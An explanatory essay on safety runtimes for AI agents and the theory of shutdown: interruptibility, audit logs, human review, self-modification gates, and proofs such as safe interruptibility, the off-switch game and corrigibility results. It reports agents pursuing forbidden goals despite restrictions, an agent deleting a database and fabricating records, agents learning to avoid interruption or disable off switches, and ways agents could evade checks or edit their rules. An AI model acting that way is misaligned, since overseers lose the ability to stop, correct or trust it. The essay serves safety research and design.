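# What an AI safety runtime assumes about stopping, auditing, human review and self-modification

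## What a safety runtime is and what it takes for granted

A safety runtime is software around an AI agent that lets people stop the agent, records what it does, passes some of its actions to a person for review, and limits how it can change itself. It operates while the agent is working, unlike safety training, which tries to shape how an AI system behaves before anyone uses it. The subject became more important in 2025, when developers released many more AI systems that act on files, accounts and websites as well as answering questions.

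The core of any such system is a model, the trained network that produces outputs. A model by itself cannot delete a file or send an e-mail. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions specified in its output. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps. The safety runtime is part of the agent's surroundings. Its code often sits inside the harness, but the harness makes actions possible, while the runtime stops, records, reviews and limits them.

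### One action, followed through

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to tidy the shared folder that holds its price lists. The agent reads the files, writes new lists, and comes to a subfolder of old ones. The model then outputs a text request to delete forty files, in a format the harness can parse, but no files have been deleted yet.

A runtime can block an action, such as this deletion, only after the agent requests it and before it happens. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a layer between agents and the computers they run on. Its policy engine compares each proposed action with written rules before the action runs, then allows it, denies it, or asks a person. The wholesaler's rules might allow reading and writing in the sales folder, deny all access to payroll, and require a person's consent for deletions. Under those rules, the deletion request would go to the office manager's screen, and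 the agent would wait.

Pausing for consent is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of papers and products, found it in 15 production systems, four plugins and five academic papers. Products differ in how much a single approval covers. The coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI ask about each command by default. But Claude Code also offers "always allow", and Copilot CLI offers permission for the whole session, so one approval can cover many later actions.

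If the manager consents, the harness deletes the files, though a well-designed harness takes precautions first. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which explains how one such agent was built, describes a check that keeps the agent from overwriting a file someone else is editing, and a hidden snapshot that makes every change to the file system reversible. It also recommends leaving dangerous tools off the agent's list instead of blocking them when the agent tries to use them, because an agent can't argue for permission to use a tool it has never seen. After the deletion, the runtime logs the proposal, the result of the rule check, the manager's consent and the outcome.

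Suppose that, halfway through, the manager sees contracts still in force among the old price lists. Their presence is a stop condition, a state in which the system should stop whether or not anyone has ordered it to. She presses the interrupt key, and from then on the harness should carry out no further action, whatever the model outputs. However, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends that if an approval prompt is open, the interrupt key should close the prompt and leave the agent running. That is convenient for a programmer who wants to dismiss the prompt, but an unpleasant surprise for someone who wants everything to halt. Stopping the agent also doesn't restore the twenty files already deleted. The snapshot does that, but it couldn't undo an e-mail if the agent had sent the contracts to a customer.

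### What the words mean

More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They also drew up ten principles for managing agents. Four concern people's control over a running agent: interruptibility, auditability, legibility and human oversight. Under the other six, an agent should have an identity others can trace, pass tests before release, withstand attacks, stay stable alongside other agents, keep behaving as it did when approved, and have only the access its current task needs. Security engineers call this last principle least privilege, and for the wholesaler it means the agent has no access to payroll. Several of these principles are existing security engineering practices.

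Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop a system at any point and the system cannot prevent it. The Singapore definition also includes reversing what the agent has done. Treating reversal separately is clearer, because the manager's interrupt key and her snapshot are separate mechanisms and either can fail without the other.

Auditability means that an outsider can establish afterwards what a system did, under which rule and on whose authority. The Singapore group separates this from legibility, which is whether anybody can understand the agent's reasons. The manager can have a complete log of forty deletions and still not know why the agent thought the contracts were price lists.

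Human review is a person's decision at a defined point in the agent's work. The Singapore group observes that nobody can approve every action of an agent that takes thousands, so it ties the amount of review to how risky and how reversible an action is. Review can therefore mean approving a deletion beforehand, watching a run as it happens, or going through a batch of actions the next day.

People easily confuse three kinds of replay: showing the stored record of a past decision, running the decision again, and running it again with something changed. Only the third can show the manager whether the agent would have spared the contracts if their file names had been clearer.

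Safety runtimes include controlled self-modification because some agents rewrite their own instructions. Our agent might add a note to itself, "files older than two years are safe to delete", and follow it from then on. A promotion gate is the check that such a change must pass before it becomes permanent. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent may write rules for itself in ordinary language, but it cannot edit the program that evaluates those rules, the gate, the stored cases the gate uses to test them, or the record of past promotions. The kernel is the part of a runtime that enforces the rules and that the agent cannot change. Designers usually want it to be fail-closed, meaning that the agent halts if the rule checker crashes.

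### A fact about the mechanism and a fact about the agent

Interruptibility is a property of the mechanism that stops an agent, while corrigibility is the agent's own disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown without deceiving the people who correct it. A system can have one without the other. An agent that would block its own shutdown but cannot reach the switch is interruptible, though not corrigible. A corrigible agent is not interruptible if the stop command in its harness has a bug. Of the two, a mechanism outside the model can supply only interruptibility.

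Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* for a broader property they call controllability, which they break into five requirements. A system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays as useful as before when no signal is present.

- Authority: a higher-priority signal beats the task the agent is working on.
- Interruptibility: an order to stop halts the work in time, including detours through other tools or other agents.
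- Runtime enforceability: the control binds during use and does not rest on training alone.
- Persistence: the control still holds many steps and many messages later.
- Auditability: people can inspect the control decisions afterwards and attribute them.

Li and colleagues built ControlBench to test current agents. It has 900 tasks in six categories of risk, including reconnaissance of a company's internal systems and evasion of compliance rules. Each task combines a goal, a safety condition and a result the agent must not bring about. They gave the tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.2. Without added safeguards, the agent kept working towards the forbidden result in 63% of tasks. Two kinds of add-on safety skills reduced this only to 58% and 59%, and the rate for internal reconnaissance never fell below 90%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked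 for another route. Li and colleagues conclude that agents treat control signals "as conversational preferences rather than binding runtime authority".

These numbers do not estimate how often an office agent misbehaves, because Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with techniques for getting models past their safety training. The agent also received the control condition as part of the text of its task, so the benchmark mostly measures how an agent responds to written instructions to hold back, which is closer to corrigibility than to interruptibility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three set-ups was a full system of outside control. The 63% is a good reason to build a mechanism that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it is no evidence of whether such a mechanism would work.

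### Why put safety in the runtime at all

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, make the case most bluntly: safety is not in the model, and the software around the model has to enforce it. (Their word "harness" covers both the harness and the safety runtime.)

Part of their argument is about how training fails. Training pushes a model towards outputs that a learned score rates highly, and that score only approximates what people want. Where it is wrong, the model can drift towards the error without anyone noticing. A rule that no deletion runs without consent can also be wrong, but its failures are visible and a programmer can fix it within hours. Training also covers a finite set of situations, and the wholesaler's folder is not one of them. An agent's report of its own work is also weak evidence that it did the work. In one of their cases, a coding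 agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then produced 4,000 fictitious users and false logs.

Ng and colleagues want a contract with two halves. The preventive half blocks bad actions, and the evidential half requires proof before a task counts as finished. If the wholesaler's agent reports "all price lists updated", the harness does not accept the report until a separate program has compared the lists with the master table.

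They treat a run as a sequence of events eᵢ = (kᵢ, tᵢ, pᵢ, hᵢ), where kᵢ is the event's type, tᵢ its time, pᵢ its content, and hᵢ its hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Each hash depends on the event and the previous hash, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so altering one entry invalidates every later hash. An event counts as hard evidence for a claim if a fixed program can accept or reject the claim without access to the agent's internal state. A re-run of a test suite is hard evidence. The model's written reasoning is soft evidence, because believing it means trusting the model.

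Three of their counts bear on whether the contract would help and whether anyone has adopted it. They collected 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026 and asked whether a working layer of safeguards could have stopped each one. They coded 40 as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable, and one (Meta's CICERO) as mainly a problem of the system's internal goals. They also read the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture the output of tools and nine capture changes to files, but only two make acceptance of the work depend on this evidence. One of the two is a benchmark, not a product, and the other, GitHub's Copilot agent, relies largely on tests the customer has written. They estimated from the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 that 8 to 12 times as many papers address alignment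 during training as address safeguards in deployment.

The incident count matters most, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already know what went wrong can nearly always name a rule that would have caught it. The wholesaler could have written "never delete a contract" before the accident, and will surely add that rule now. Ng and colleagues seem right to present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern rather than as causal proof. The paper count measures attention, not effect. It probably also overstates how neglected deployment work is, because much of that work appears in product documentation and technical reports, as they point out.

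Ng and colleagues also state the proposition that several monitors, each watching a separate kind of event and enforcing one rule, together enforce all the rules. The proof is the standard one for combining simple monitoring programs, but it covers only the events that the monitors observe. It depends on what security engineers call complete mediation, where every contact between the model and the world passes through the harness, and no theorem about monitors can guarantee that.

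The opposing view is that a runtime without an aligned model only delays the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent will find an action that no rule forbids, or a way round the rules altogether. Some builders of runtimes concede much of this. Jonathan Fahey, whose project *ArkEcho* checks a model's outputs against fixed rules and logs every decision, reports about 91% fewer unsafe outputs in small pilots, but cautions that nobody in them was trying to defeat the system. He lists several problems the project does not solve, including the model's inner objectives, badly written policies, and a very capable model that crafts outputs to pass the checks. The Singapore group's principles similarly cover agents that malfunction or that somebody has compromised or misused, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and pursue the wrong goals.

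Ng and colleagues reply that a system capable enough to ignore outside limits is also capable enough to behave deceptively while people evaluate it, so alignment alone is not enough either. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that a runtime would contain such a system, and they claim only that runtime checks are effective in current deployments. Li and colleagues make the more easily defended claim that both are necessary, since alignment makes unsafe behaviour less likely and control determines whether anyone can intervene when it happens anyway. This evidence supports using runtimes to guard against agents' mistakes, but leaves open whether they work against agents that try to get around them. The time a runtime gains is still useful if someone uses it.

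### Seven assumptions

For a runtime to make an agent safe, and not merely well documented, seven things have to be true.

1. **The stop works whatever the agent wants.** The manager's interrupt key must halt an agent whose goal is a tidy folder just as surely as one with no stake in the matter.

2. **Being stoppable does not distort what the agent learns or pursues.** Suppose the manager always interrupts when the agent touches contracts, and the agent learns from each day's results. It might learn to leave contracts alone, or to deal with them while she is at lunch. Safe interruptibility is the narrower property that interruptions teach a learning agent neither to seek nor to avoid them.

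3. **Someone or something notices in time.** A forum post, *What if the dangerous moment isn't when AI gets smarter*, describes a system that people can shut down, that does not resist modification and does not avoid interruption, and that does damage all the same, because it sends payments or deletes data faster than a reviewer can catch the mistake. Forty deletions take well under a second.

4. **The record is complete.** Chained hashes expose an altered entry. They cannot expose an action that never reached the log.

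5. **Re-running a decision shows why the agent made it.** A model can give different answers to the same input, and even an identical answer leaves open what produced it.

6. **The reviewer understands the request and is free to refuse.** By the two-hundredth prompt the manager may be clicking without reading. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* warns that users who must approve the same operations every session end up approving everything automatically. She may also have a boss who wants the folder tidy by five o'clock.

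7. **The agent cannot alter whatever enforces the rules.** *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* states this openly as a premise of its design. Ordinary practice is looser: *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the harnesses it examined run the agent's actions directly on the host machine with no isolation, and that another 45% use a separate process with only partial separation. If the wholesaler keeps the rule file in the shared folder, the agent that tidies the folder can tidy the rules.

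## Two proofs that an agent can accept being stopped

The first two assumptions would be easier to satisfy if an agent had no reason to interfere with the interrupt key. In 2016 two groups of researchers published proofs that such agents are possible. One concerns how an agent learns, and the other what it is uncertain about. The mathematics is not in dispute, but both proofs depend on conditions that a working agent may not meet.

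### A learner that takes no account of interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. It tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings in the most reward over time. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now. Many algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), where each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but occasionally picks one at random to test its estimates.

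Interruptions can spoil this process. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors and sort, even though the owner still wants the boxes brought in. The owner didn't intend the shutdowns as feedback on the job, but the robot learns from them anyway because they appear in its data as part of the task.

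Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the interruption part of the agent's behaviour instead of part of its surroundings. When an operator presses the button, the robot temporarily follows another policy, such as standing still, and in the data it looks as if the robot had chosen to stand still. Whether this helps depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, corrects its table after each step by the rule

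Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that the agent takes next.

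Suppose the current step earns nothing, and in the next state carrying on is worth 10 and halting is worth 0. Half the time, an operator forces the agent to halt. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning always moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best next action even when the operator prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 9 after an uninterrupted step and towards 0 after an interrupted one, which averages 4.5. If another route is worth 6 and nobody interrupts the agent there, the Sarsa agent will learn to take it, but the Q-learning agent won't.

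The example works only because the interruption replaces the agent's action. If the operator cut the power instead, the agent would sometimes land in an "interrupted" state where it could gain nothing, and Q-learning would average 4.5 as well. An interrupt key that lets a model keep proposing actions but blocks them resembles the power cut, unless the training data record the halt as the agent's own action.

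### What the theorem requires

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, whatever the pattern of interruptions, it ends up choosing actions as good as those of an optimal agent that nobody interrupts. They prove that Q-learning has this property under the following conditions.

- The agent's world has finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.
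- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The agent makes fewer and fewer random choices, yet it still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- The probability that a press of the button takes effect rises to 1 over time.

Sarsa fails even under these conditions. In the counterexample, one state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and a second gives 1, but in the second state the operator can force the agent into an action that gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, an uninterrupted agent gets a total of 2 by heading for the second state and 1.8 by staying away from it. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second state yields at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.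 Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the update, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one that the interruption imposed.

The proof needs some presses of the button to have no effect, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place never finds out what would have happened there. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, a press at step t works with probability 1 − c′/log t. With c′ set to 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of presses still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones. Even so, the second assumption partly conflicts with the first, because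 for this kind of learner the guarantee of undistorted learning needs a stop that is not quite reliable. Such a stop may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in the wholesaler's office. The conflict affects only agents that go on learning in use, after the button is installed.

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to answer the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They prove a weaker version of the result, in which the losses vanish only on average over time. It applies to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the view that enough intelligence makes resistance inevitable. The proof gives little evidence about whether a capable agent built by ordinary methods would resist.

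Two further limits matter for present-day agents. First, Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers mostly use algorithms of this kind to train language models by reinforcement learning. Second, a safely interruptible agent by definition acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to leave its work in a state that is safe to abandon. Orseau and Armstrong raise a version of this problem in which an operator stops the agent at two o'clock every morning. The agent ought to prepare for this, and they think it may need a completely different solution.

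### Tests with one agent and with several

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in a small grid world. The agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. One square in the corridor interrupts the agent with 50% probability and holds it there until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption, so an agent that maximizes only reward should detour to step on it. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it is following, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theorem predicts.

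Rainbow's success depended on a small change to the code, which made the program learn from the move that took place when an interruption overrode the one the agent had proposed. If the data had contained the proposed move instead, walking towards the goal would have appeared to fail often in the corridor. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on which move the software around the agent records.

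Another of their tests shows a drawback of this indifference. A flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way to some gold worth 50, and drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drinks the whisky because its Q-learning estimates assume that it will follow the best policy afterwards. This assumption leads it to disregard its own impairment as well as an operator's overrides. The same program with Sarsa's update rule learns to walk round the flask.

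Learning agents that share an environment can also learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front of Bob's. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car arrives sooner if Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even though his brake works perfectly. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not prevent this.

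El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions do not affect the next update, given the agents' current tables, the state and the action taken. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent can see what all the others do. It fails if the agents see only their own actions, because each one learns the interrupted behaviour of the rest. They show that agents able to detect interruptions can fix this by removing the affected experiences before learning from the remainder. If the wholesaler ran several learning agents in one folder, halting one would not be enough, because the others would also have to know that someone had halted it.

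### An agent that waits because it is unsure

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot that plans ahead and is sure of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They propose a robot that aims to maximise a particular person's utility (a number for how good the outcome is for her) without knowing exactly what that utility is.

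The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose for now that she knows U and decides rationally. She lets the robot proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Before she decides, the robot therefore values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. Without her, the robot has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The value of waiting is the difference:

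Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ cannot be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is the best choice.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the forty deletions are worth +10 and a 0.3 probability that they are worth −20, because some of the files may be live contracts. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the manager stops the deletions if they are bad. Leaving the interrupt key alone therefore gains the agent 6, the expected loss that the manager prevents.

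The agent gains from waiting only because her decision depends on U. If she pressed the key at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of E[U], and the agent would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad, the expected value of waiting is 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when e is 6/13, or about 0.46. An agent with these beliefs would therefore wait even for a manager whose judgement was barely better than a coin toss. If the agent is confident, a much lower error rate is enough to make acting at once the better choice.

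| The agent's belief about U | Acting at once | Waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (70%) or −20 (30%) | 1 | 7 − 13e | about 46% |
| +10 (99%) or −20 (1%) | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% |
| +10 (99%) or −500 (1%) | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9e | about 34% |
| +10 (certain) | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

An agent certain that U is +10 does not wait for a fallible human. A confident agent has more reason to wait when its remaining doubt concerns a disaster, as the row with a possible loss of 500 shows. A designer who relies on this argument should therefore worry most about an agent that underestimates the risk of rare disasters.

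Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out a more realistic case, in which the person errs mainly when little is at stake and the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overruling had nothing to do with U.

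They accept that the calculation can favour ignoring the person, and they think this is sometimes right. Their example, which few people would dispute, is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But in this model the robot itself estimates how reliable the person is, so a robot that rates an office manager as little better than a toddler has the same reason to ignore her.

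The agent does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that leads it to wait more readily but achieve less. The loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from, so this safeguard reduces its usefulness most in the complicated work for which people want agents.

Later work generalises the model, but it still depends on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human irrationality, and shows that five statistics determine what the robot does. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to infer the person's utilities from what she communicates. It never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

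### Objections to the off-switch argument

All of this assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case where it isn't to future work, and Ryan Carey took it up in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL is the theory of cooperative learning behind the off-switch game. For example, the programmers might let the agent be uncertain about how much the manager values tidiness, speed and disk space, but forget that a file can have legal force. On every hypothesis the agent has, deleting old files is good for the manager. When she reaches for the interrupt key, the agent can explain this only as a mistake, and it has no reason to let her make it.

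One reply is that programmers should give the agent a wider range of hypotheses. This helps only if the range leaves room for considerations the programmers have not thought of, and a range that wide makes the agent less useful. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works as intended. Safety would then not depend on the whole model of human values being right, which is close to the reasoning behind a kernel.

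In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) doubts the assumptions about how the agent reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth points out that the theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. An agent built to give special weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. An agent that doubts its own updating may refuse it too. That doubt would be reasonable, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and real agents can only approximate it.

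A referee suggested to Neth that developers could avoid building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth calls this reasonable but sees a drawback, because many people are cautious about risk and may want agents that share their caution. A better defence is that a small chance of faulty updating gives an agent reason to refuse information in some situations, but Neth's argument doesn't show that those situations are common. The objection therefore removes the guarantee without showing that agents will usually refuse to wait.

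Neth's other objection is more damaging, because it holds even for a perfect reasoner. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. He believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. Now suppose a noisy line flips Alice's answer between "yes" and "no" 2% of the time. Asking and then doing what Alice seems to say yields about 39.7, so Rob does better by booking without asking.

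Rob might still ask Alice before deciding. If Rob hears "no", it should conclude that Alice probably did refuse. But the booking still has an expected value of about +2.8, because she loses at most 10 if the refusal was real and may gain up to 90 if it wasn't. An agent can therefore value what a person tells it and still not do what she says. In the off-switch game's defence, Alice has little to lose here, and an agent has more reason to defer when it might do more harm. But it defers only as long as it calculates that deferring has the higher expected value.

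The theorem about free information also assumes that asking the question doesn't change what anyone wants. Neth mentions, but sets aside, the worry that Rob has an incentive to shift Alice's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, defines a stricter property called shutdown instructability, which roughly requires the agent to follow an overseer's instruction to shut down and not to improperly influence the overseer. The off-switch game takes the person's judgement as given, whereas shutdown instructability requires the agent to leave it intact. That makes it a better standard for the wholesaler's agent, which writes the messages on which the manager bases her decision. The difficulty in meeting it is that somebody has to specify which influences are improper.

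### An agent that hands over control unasked

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that gives up control without anyone pressing a button. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a very low reward, −L, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose.

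At each step the program computes the average discounted reward that the agent can expect from then on. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor, which is a human operator or another policy that the designers trust, chooses the next action. The program also hands control to a mentor at random, for longer and longer stretches, so that the agent can learn from what its mentors do. The probability of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), which is one in ten at the thousandth step and one in a hundred at the millionth.

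Only low predicted value or chance triggers a handover to a mentor; a human order does not. Low predicted value works as a stop condition that the program detects for itself. With L = 99, a 2% probability that every reward from now on will be −99 is enough to trigger it, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. Such probabilities persist in unfamiliar situations because the agent's prior, its initial spread of belief over possible worlds, includes worlds in which everything turns bad as soon as some simple new event occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can describe unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. They also prove that the expected number of handovers for safety stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

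The agent is uncomputable, so for now the proof applies only to an idealized agent. The agent also treats welcome and unwelcome novelty alike, and its safety depends on its mentors never causing the disaster themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with agents that plan as though the shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that ignored it. It could then "play dead" when somebody presses the button, and try to remove this weakness through persuasion or power. The handcuffed agent also plans as if it would never have to yield, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its trigger is internal and lets a mentor step in when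 something unexpected goes wrong. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it in experiments. A runtime built on the idea would still need an ordinary stop button, because the manager may see contracts among the price lists while the agent's predicted value remains high.

### Indifference, evidence and orders

The Q-learning agent leaves the button alone because its learning ignores the stop, so neither a halt by the manager nor one by a faulty sensor changes its estimates. The off-switch agent does so because it treats the stop as evidence about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that their robot can tell a shutdown by a person from one caused by lightning, and that its willingness to wait depends on being able to do so.

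If the manager in the wholesaler's office halted the Q-learning agent over the contracts, it would return to them the next morning with its estimates unchanged, and every morning after that until somebody corrected its reward. The off-switch agent, by contrast, would conclude from a single halt that the contracts matter. But the more it learned about her wishes, the less it would gain by waiting for her, and the lower the error rate it would tolerate from her before bypassing her.

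Suppose she presses the key by mistake and the agent has good evidence of the mistake. The override still halts the Q-learning agent, provided the button works. The off-switch agent weighs the order against its other evidence and may disable the switch if it can reach it. An employee might stop simply because his manager has the authority to tell him to, even though he thinks she is wrong. Unlike him, neither agent treats the order as binding in itself. The proofs also don't show that capable agents in general will leave the button alone, and the three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that many would not.

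## A theorem that capable agents resist shutdown, and a reply to it

Those three theorems address a problem that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had posed nine years earlier. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
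- It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

They then looked for a goal that would give an agent the right attitude to a single shutdown button. They didn't find one.

### Paying the agent not to mind

Suppose the agent scores outcomes one way until somebody presses the button, and afterwards another way that rewards halting. If a tidy folder is worth 10 to the wholesaler's agent and halting on command is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping the manager away from the interrupt key. If halting is worth 20, the agent gains by getting her to press the key. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else would press it.

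The obvious repair is to make the two cases worth the same, an idea that goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the score for halting includes a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N is the ordinary score and U_S is the score that rewards halting. The correction adds the score the agent would have got without a press and subtracts the score it expects to get from halting. This agent provably halts when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any score, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

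Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything for a benefit that comes only after a press. Suppose the wholesaler's agent starts a helper program to convert old files, and connecting the helper to the interrupt key would take a minute. If the helper keeps running after a press, U_S is lower, but the correction exactly offsets the loss. The agent therefore doesn't take the minute to connect it, and so fails the fourth requirement.

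The agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed, which gives it a reason to get itself shut down after any bad news. In an example from the paper, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

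Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". A runtime around an uncooperative agent is such a system, so their objection is a reason to want other safeguards as well as a runtime.

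### Prevent, leave or cause

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the difficulty more general. His agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, and then it expects the button to be pressed with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. The choice changes nothing else. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, in which "prefers" means only that the agent acts as if it had a preference.

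1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do after each action.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
4. Shifting probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
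6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

The proof starts with the third, fourth and fifth assumptions, which together imply that the agent ranks "the button stays unpressed" the same however it brought that about, and likewise "somebody presses the button". The second assumption implies that each action is a gamble between these two outcomes, and the sixth that the agent chooses the gamble with the best chance of the outcome it prefers. An agent that prefers the button unpressed therefore always tries to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed always tries to cause one.

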